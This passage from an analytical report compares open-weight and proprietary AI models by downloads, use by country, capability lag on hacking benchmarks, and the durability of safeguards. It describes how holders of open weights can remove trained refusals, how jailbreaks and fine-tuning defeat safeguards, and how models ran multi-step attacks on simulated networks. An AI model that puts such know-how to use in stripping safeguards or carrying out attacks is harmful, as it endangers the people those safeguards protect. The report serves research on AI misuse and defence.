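The difference comes partly from what counts as a download. Lambert and Brand count every request to Hugging Face for a model's files. A company that copies a model once and serves it to millions of people therefore adds one download, while an automated test that fetches the files whenever a programmer changes some code can add hundreds. vLLM, a popular program for running models, has automated tests that download OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. Small models are the most convenient for such tests, so repeated downloads probably inflate Qwen's total more than DeepSeek's.

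Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to remove distortions from Hugging Face download counts. Several of them work at the company, and they had access to its internal records. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. They also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, since much of that traffic comes from outdated software.

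| | Lambert and Brand | Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | About 1,500 language models | 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators |
| Period compared | November 2023 to March 2026 | Models created from August 2024 to August 2025 |
| Repeated downloads | Counted, with a filter for unusual spikes in the older data | At most one per user per day |
| China | 1.15 billion downloads | 17.1% of downloads |
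| United States | 723 million downloads | 15.8% of downloads |

The narrower lead is compatible with Lambert and Brand's findings. Longpre and colleagues' data end in August 2025, just after China moved ahead in Lambert and Brand's count, and most of the gap opened later. Longpre and colleagues' national shares are also low because they put 33.8% of downloads under individual users with no affiliation and 23.8% under international or online groups. Many of these groups repackage other developers' models, for instance by compressing them to run on a laptop. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads. When it repackages a DeepSeek model, the downloads are credited to the group, not to China.

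The two studies disagree more about which Chinese developer was ahead. Longpre and colleagues give DeepSeek 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%. Lambert and Brand count 325 million downloads for Qwen by September 2025 and 128 million for DeepSeek by January 2026. Repeated downloads of small Qwen models could explain much of this difference, although repackaging may have affected the two developers differently. Both studies find that China overtook the United States in 2025, but its lead of over 400 million downloads is a poor measure of how many more people use Chinese models.

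### Use by country

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI in each country. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which starts with anonymous data from Microsoft's products and adjusts for differences in access to devices. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the share at 16.3% worldwide in the second half of 2025, with 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South. By March 2026, it had risen to 17.8% worldwide, 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

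OpenRouter instead measures where the accounts that pay for tokens have their billing addresses. Both sources' figures in this table combine open-weight and proprietary models.

| Country | Working-age people using AI, second half of 2025 | Share of OpenRouter's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 28.3% | 47.2% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 9.2% |
| Germany | 28.6% | 7.5% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 2.9% |
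| Netherlands | 38.9% | 2.7% |
| United Kingdom | 38.9% | 2.5% |
| Canada | 35.0% | 1.9% |

China had 6.0% of OpenRouter's tokens, India 1.6% and all of Africa 0.5%. Singapore, with about six million people, had more than five times India's share, probably because international companies pay their bills there. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since Aubakirova and colleagues give North America a smaller share than the United States and Canada combined.

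Billing data can still show that Chinese models had many foreign users. Chinese open-weight models processed an average of 13% of OpenRouter's tokens over the year, while accounts in China bought only 6% of all tokens. Even if those accounts had used only Chinese models, about half of the models' use would have come from accounts elsewhere, though some of these may belong to Chinese developers who pay through Singapore. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) reported that by 11 October 2026, Chinese models had been ahead of American ones in weekly use on OpenRouter for 24 weeks in a row.

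Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, had a market share of 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Its estimates were about 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria and between 11% and 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). DeepSeek was little used in North America and Europe.

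Microsoft partly credits openness for this pattern, but the figures seem mainly to reflect DeepSeek's free chatbot. People who use the chatbot send their text to a company's servers, as ChatGPT users do, and gain none of the control that comes with holding the weights. DeepSeek could have made the chatbot free while keeping its weights private. Most of the countries where it did best restrict American services or cannot easily get them, so many people there had few alternatives. ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek also tended to do well where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Openness may have helped indirectly, because DeepSeek's licence lets phone makers and telecom companies build the model into their own products.

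A high share can also mean few users, as in Belarus and Cuba, where overall AI use was low. The African estimates deserve particular caution because Microsoft's data come from its own products and are probably least reliable where most people go online with a phone.

### South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

South Korea had one of the fastest increases in AI use, from 25.9% of working-age people in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in March 2026. The government set up a National AI Strategy Committee in September 2025 and passed the AI Basic Act, which combines support for the industry with regulation. These policies promoted AI in general, and the public mostly chose a proprietary product, ChatGPT. South Korea became ChatGPT's second-largest market for paid subscriptions, while DeepSeek was barely used there despite being free.

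AI models' improved Korean probably contributed more to their adoption in South Korea than openness or price did. On a benchmark based on the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. According to Microsoft, an April 2025 craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli also helped by introducing millions of Koreans to ChatGPT.

The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate of AI use in Microsoft's ranking, at 70.1% in March 2026. In October 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out, it appointed a minister for AI. It also adopted a national AI strategy for nine sectors that year. It later offered special visas to attract AI specialists and let companies test products under relaxed rules. The country also trains its own models, including K2-Horizon, but Microsoft's figures do not show which models residents use.

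### Why the supply moved to China

Meta's retreat, a common explanation for Qwen's rise, fits the collapse of Llama on OpenRouter better than it fits the download figures. The rise of Alibaba's Qwen began with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, seven months before Llama 4 disappointed users. Llama's total downloads also kept growing, from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, while Qwen's grew from 325 million to 942 million.

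The quality of the Chinese models is a more convincing reason for their lead in downloads. On Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best Chinese open-weight model overtook the best American one in December 2024, about seven months before China took the lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand argue that a small advantage in quality can lead to much greater use, because people choosing among open models tend to take the best available. Chinese developers also released many models. Alibaba, for example, released more than 100 open-weight models in the Qwen 2.5 family in 2024 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

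Low prices may have drawn customers from proprietary models to open-weight ones, but they are a weaker explanation for why customers chose Chinese models, since Llama and gpt-oss were also free to download. Low prices alone also did not win customers. Aubakirova and colleagues found very little use on OpenRouter of Qwen 2 7B Instruct, which cost about five cents per million tokens, or IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro, which cost about four.

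The Chinese government has encouraged openness for years. Its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 supported open-source communities and the sharing of software and datasets, and a 2025 policy document called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. Xi Jinping promised support in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that Beijing also launched an international AI organisation there. Official approval probably made publishing weights less risky for Chinese companies. But the policy began well before the shift, and these documents don't show that Alibaba or DeepSeek would otherwise have kept their models private. Lim and Wen write that openness suits Xi's diplomatic message but wasn't necessarily planned for that purpose.

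American chip export controls are the most disputed cause. Jin and colleagues argue that when a country may lose access to foreign technology, models that it can run and modify at home become more valuable. They tested this by comparing the number of GitHub forks, which are copies developers make of other people's code, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, two rounds of chip controls in October 2022 and October 2023, and a further tightening in December 2024. After these events, forks of code related to language models rose by 0.143 per repository per week among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American.

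Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and there are good reasons not to treat it as causal. They inferred each developer's country from the time of day, assigning activity recorded before 18:00 to China and later activity to the United States. GitHub's records normally use Universal Time. If these do too, the "Chinese" hours also cover the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. DeepSeek V3 came out less than four weeks after the last event, within the five weeks that the study covers. The release of this popular Chinese model could have caused a burst of copying without any change in export rules. In addition, forks measure developers' interest in code, not companies' reasons for publishing weights.

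Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers wrote more papers on saving computing power after the October 2022 export controls, compared with American researchers. But they compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's output, and China's total output of AI research was also growing quickly. Their evidence from DeepSeek is more direct. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules, so the controls affected how its engineers worked.

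Chip shortages could also encourage openness because a developer that lacks the chips to serve many customers can still gain users by letting other companies run its model. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3, which is consistent with this explanation, but it is only one case.

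## How far open-weight models trail in capability

The widely downloaded Chinese models were still weaker than the best proprietary ones. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the leading open-weight models three to eight months behind. The lag tended to be shorter on general tests and longer on hacking and other multi-step tasks.

### Points and months

The gap can be stated in points or in months. The score difference is the best proprietary model's score minus the best open-weight model's score on one date. The capability lag is the time between the first proprietary model to reach a score and the first open-weight model to match it. If an open-weight model comes out on day d with score s, and F(t) is the best score of any proprietary model released by day t, then:

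Score difference = F(d) − s

Capability lag = d − (the first day t on which F(t) was at least s)

The gap in scores between open-weight and proprietary models can shrink while the lag in time stays the same. Suppose the best proprietary model scores 60 out of 100 on a test in January, 90 in July and 98 the next January, and open-weight models match each score six months later. The lag is always six months, but the score gap falls from 30 points in July to 8 in January because the proprietary models have few questions left to get right. A test that nearly every model passes therefore makes the gap look small. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a version of the science test that Nagle and Yue used, from its index in September 2026 for this reason.

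Excluding questions that frontier models already solve can widen the measured gap between models. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. Seven frontier models had solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis (2026) uses only the other 40. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on these and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a difference of 27 points. If both models would also have solved the 30 easier questions, the difference on the full set would have been about 15 points (84% against 69%).

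The lag has a different weakness because it ignores how far ahead the newest proprietary model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on an index from the same firm in June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, released about a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60. Its release increased the score difference but did not lengthen GLM-5.2's lag.

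### The UK study of hacking skills

The most detailed public measurement of the lag concerns cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when they were released.

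The first part used 70 narrow tasks that tested skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen required a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and the last eight usually required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

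At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and gave the model a foothold in them. It published detailed results for one range, "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

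On AISI's cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer ranges.

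Together, the two parts gave a lag of 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. The lag probably narrowed, but the new estimate depends on only two models, and the two ranges overlap. The models that GLM-5.2 matched also predate April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances, so defenders may have more or less time to prepare than the past lag suggests.

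The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts. The per-task costs exclude any task that either model sometimes failed, so they are a poor guide to the cost of harder tasks.

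AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not adapt its testing software to get their best performance. However, the ranges are easier than a well-defended company network, since they have no human defenders and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The study covers only hacking, so the lag it found may not apply to medicine or translation.

### Working out the lag of GLM-5.2

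GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June 2026, taken here as 16 June. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Opus 4.6's release date as 5 February, so the lag behind it on AISI's narrow tasks is 131 days, or 4.3 months. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, so the lag behind it on the range is 204 days, or 6.7 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI found the model's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 and its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December 2025.

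| Test | Proprietary model with similar results | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's tests overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

The longest of these lags is about twice the shortest, even though all of them are for the same model. The two institutes agree closely on narrow hacking skills, which makes that result more credible. But in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 was further behind overall than in hacking, an exception to the common belief that open-weight models lag most in hacking. Even with a lag of only four months, GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, according to CAISI's full assessment.

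### General measures in 2025 and 2026

The gap had narrowed quickly before 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared models on four tests, scoring each as a percentage of the best result of the period. The open-weight Llama 2 averaged 39.9 and the proprietary GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7. In December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 averaged 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o's 95.5. GPT-4o had come out that May, so DeepSeek V3 still trailed it by about seven months.

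Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that leading open-weight models trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. From January to May 2026, the gap averaged four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening.

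Four months may be a low estimate. The 8-point gap was similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. But the scores are uncertain, and the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the lower figure more than eight months before Kimi K2.6 came out, and the upper figure is higher than the score of GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the strongest proprietary models then on sale. Some of the error probably affects every model's score in the same direction, so the lag is less uncertain than this interval suggests. Even so, a change from three months to four is too small to establish a trend.

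AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on eight tests from the Artificial Analysis index and by up to eight months on tests by the non-profit METR. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. AISI calculated the lags by measuring how long after each leading closed model's release an open model matched it. Some of the newest closed models had not yet been matched, and an average that leaves them out will tend to understate the lag.

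| Data from | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | AISI's hacking tests | 6 to 10 months |
| Late 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| Late 2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 4 months |
| Late 2025 | METR's time horizons | Up to 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI's furniture assembly test | About 7 months |
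| October 2026 | Epoch AI's index of hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models reason about 60 photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. When scores rise this fast, a seven-month lag can mean a very large difference in capability.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* applies a METR-style measurement to hacking and puts the lag of GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, at 5.7 months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. That lag is towards the upper end of AISI's July estimate, so there is no sign that the lag in hacking kept shrinking after the advances of April 2026.

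These figures describe the largest open-weight models, which few people can run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the performance of frontier models.

### Why the estimates disagree

Task length explains part of the difference. AISI suggests that open models may struggle more than closed ones with long tasks. That would fit both the longer lag on METR's tests and GLM-5.2's stall halfway through an attack. It would also follow from the earlier example of a 50-step job.

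AISI also suggests that developers behind the frontier tune their models more heavily to well-known public tests. The Artificial Analysis index provides some evidence for this. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model scored 55 when it launched in October 2026, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 53 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Four days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, with 60% of it based on private questions or answers. On this version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and fell behind Gemini 4 Argon at 50, while Opus 5.5 still led with 58.

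The gap grew from three points to twelve in less than a week, although the models had not changed. Tuning to public tests could explain this, but the firm had also replaced old tests with harder ones, which would widen the gap anyway. The choice of tests matters even within programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model. On FrontierCode 2.0, where a model's change to real software passes only if the project's maintainers would accept it, the best open-weight model scored 28% and Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

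The measured gap can also depend on how much computing testers allow. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the new index at its maximum effort setting but only 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, therefore trailed Opus 5.5 by twelve points at the maximum setting but led it by eleven at the lowest. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, giving GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed raised its time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A study that gives every model a small token budget may miss much of what the strongest can do. AISI checked for this by repeating its comparison with 50 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same proprietary models.

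Almost all these measurements, like Raschka's, leave out models that labs have not released. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so a comparison limited to models on general sale would understate the lag by missing the time when the capability existed but was not on sale. Nobody outside the companies knows how much longer the true lag is.

### Kimi K3 and distillation

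Kimi K3 was close to the frontier on general tests but far behind it in hacking. When its weights came out, it was 95 days behind on the general index that Raschka used. If Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026, as planned, the frontier score that K3 matched dates from 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

A joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3's hacking skills with ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%, but the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on an average of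 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never achieved it.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Step 17 is less than half the work, because the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. The two most reliable proprietary models completed it six and seven times out of ten.

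These results are preliminary. The institutes chose only a few tests because of limits on how they could run Kimi K3, and its place in CAISI's overall hacking ranking depends on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

The 44-point gap on ExploitBench could reflect a lag of only four or five months, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their advances just three months before Kimi K3 appeared. The results are still hard to reconcile with Kimi K3's general scores. If it had matched GPT-5.5 across the board, it should have come much closer to the leading models in hacking.

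The Decoder's explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Those answers contain worked solutions that would otherwise take a lot of computing or expert labour to produce. Distillation shortens the lag but cannot remove it on its own, because the developer has to wait until the stronger model is available. It also passes on only the skills that appear in the answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so answers collected from Claude would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little about advanced cyberattacks. A model trained on them could do well on general tests and poorly on ExploitBench.

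The explanation fits the scores and the White House's allegation that Moonshot distilled Fable, but the institutes did not test it. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training for security work. Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Kimi K3 appeared, and export controls interrupted access to it that summer, so its answers could have influenced the last stages of Kimi K3's training but hardly the main run. Earlier Claude models could have influenced the main run if Moonshot had also used them.

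At least one open-weight developer soon overcame the limits seen in Kimi K3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and favours controls on such models, but Epoch AI puts the lag at a similar six to seven months.

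Closed developers may find other advantages that are harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests they could train models continuously on feedback from their own users. A developer whose model runs mostly on other companies' machines sees much less of that feedback.

### The position in December 2026

In Raschka's comparison on the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag would have been 52 days if measured on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model.

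| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag of the five, but it was only a week shorter than Llama 3.1's more than two years earlier. In between, the lag rose and fell with individual releases. American open-weight developers were about three months behind Chinese ones. A short lag on this index is compatible with the twelve-point difference on the firm's newer tests, where Kimi K3.1 Pro did worst on expert questions and scientific research tasks. It scored 34% on the research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

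Proprietary developers also trail one another. In October, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that this was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. A two-month lag is therefore no reason to rule out a model for most commercial work.

Forecasts that open-weight models would catch up have been inaccurate so far. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the same kind of chart of scores over time to forecast that a frontier-level open model would be released on 3 December 2026. On that day, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 points. Interconnects predicts that open models will remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

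## Whether safeguards survive public release

An open-weight model that matches a proprietary one in capability has weaker protection against misuse. Filters, monitoring and account bans work only where someone controls access, and people who hold a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is much harder to undo than trained refusals. In experiments, this has worked well for biological knowledge in small models, but it made only a modest difference to the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

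### Safeguards around the model and inside it

A company that runs its own model can screen requests and answers with classifiers, which are smaller models trained to spot dangerous content. The company can update these classifiers when someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

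Hosted versions of an open model can keep some safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Z.ai can still guard the version of GLM-5.2 it runs itself. Other companies are making safeguards that anyone can add to an open model. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, is a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A school could use it to keep its chatbot from giving pupils harmful answers, but an attacker running the same model would leave it out.

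| Safeguard | Proprietary model | Open-weight model on a host's service | Open-weight copy on a user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring | The developer runs them | The host can run them | Only if the user wants them |
| Account bans | The developer can ban users | The host can, but users can go elsewhere | None |
| Withdrawal | The developer can stop offering the model | One host can stop while others continue | Nobody can recall the copy |
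| Trained refusals | Users can sometimes get around them | The same, unless the host changes the weights | The user can remove them |
| Knowledge left out of training | Missing unless the developer adds it | Missing unless the host adds it | Missing unless the user adds it |

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but seems to leave most of the underlying knowledge in place, which would explain why developers have struggled to make refusals permanent. Researchers have tried to build models that resist later modification, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training could undo the existing methods within a few hundred steps.

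Refusals are still worth having in an open-weight model because they can stop casual requests, and many people use the model through a host that has not changed the weights. But they are a poor reason to publish a model that would be dangerous without them.

### Removing dangerous material before training

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or at AISI, tested a more lasting safeguard, which is to keep dangerous facts out of a model's training data. An attacker then has to teach the model those facts and can't simply uncover them. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used unfiltered data for one model, and for the others they filtered out text related to biological threats.

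The filter began with a list of keywords, such as "pathogen". In the main training stage, it removed every document that contained two or more of them, which was only about 8% of the total. For the last stage, which used more specialised text, the researchers compared two versions. The strict one removed every document the keywords flagged, or 9.4%. In the other, a small language model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples checked the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were kept, so only 5.0% were removed. The extra check used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

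O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second test in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their scores on subjects other than biology did not noticeably fall.

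O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on related scientific text. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. When the researchers instead used ordinary encyclopedia articles, the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats. This matters for companies that fine-tune a model on their own documents and could make it less safe without meaning to.

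In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training, since the 305 million tokens amount to about 1/1,800 of the text used to train each model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. Creating the public dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000, and a dataset of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. That would be a serious obstacle for a novice, but much less of one for a government laboratory that already employs the experts. It is unknown how much such data an attacker would need.

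Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well. They argue that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. This is a fair point about a model that only answers quiz questions, but a more capable one might help a novice understand a technical paper and plan the work. Combining filtering with "circuit breaking", which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text, reduced the problem, but no combination they tried withstood every attack.

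Filtering training data probably works better against some dangers than others. Two earlier projects removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small fraction of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to obey harmful instructions. They also trained models on biology documents that Claude had rewritten to be false. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the tests, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

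These were small models without the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and they were weaker than other models of their size. The results are strong evidence that filtering can keep working after refusals fail, but much weaker evidence that it would do so in models with hundreds of times as many parameters, which might infer the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

### Dangerous knowledge in a removable part

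Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Anthropic calls it a "blunt instrument", because a developer that wanted one model with advanced virology and another without it would have to train both. That would be prohibitively expensive for a frontier model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Before training starts, developers add a small group of extra weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. During training on biology text, the software updates the biology module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes. Most of what the model learns about biology is therefore stored in that module, and deleting it after training removes the model's ability in the subject.

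Roland and colleagues first tried this on children's stories, using a model with just 26 million parameters. They gave four of the 48 story topics, including aliens, their own modules. When they deleted a topic's module, the model performed almost exactly like one trained without stories on that topic.

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each subject supplied about 40 million tokens, against 16 billion tokens of general text. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as leaving the subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on malicious data, both the GRAM models and the filtered models resisted strongly. When they used a method that tried to erase knowledge from a finished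 model, most of the knowledge came back.

One training run with four modules gives 16 possible versions of the model, since each module can be present or absent. GRAM also worked better than filtering when data was badly labelled. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data, filtering treated unlabelled virology as ordinary text, and the model learned it. With GRAM, much of that knowledge still went into the virology module. This could be an advantage, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

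Roland and colleagues wrote mainly about giving different customers different versions of a model. A developer could apply this to an open release by publishing the weights without the sensitive modules and offering the full model to vetted laboratories through an API. The method is the modular training that Amodei mentioned in Anthropic's July statement. It would also partly address the objections to withholding weights, since the public could still have most of the model.

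So far this is only a possibility. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models, and Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to make a GRAM model follow instructions. Their largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Roland and colleagues measured a model's ability in the removed subjects by how much training an ordinary model of the same size would need to perform equally well. By this measure, removal worked better in larger models, but in absolute terms larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones. A very large model could therefore lose most of its virology by this measure and still know enough to be a concern.

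### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a rare measurement from a leading open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased, and traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general mid-training data and a set of security tasks in post-training. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming.

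It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and succeeded if it ran code of its choice within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
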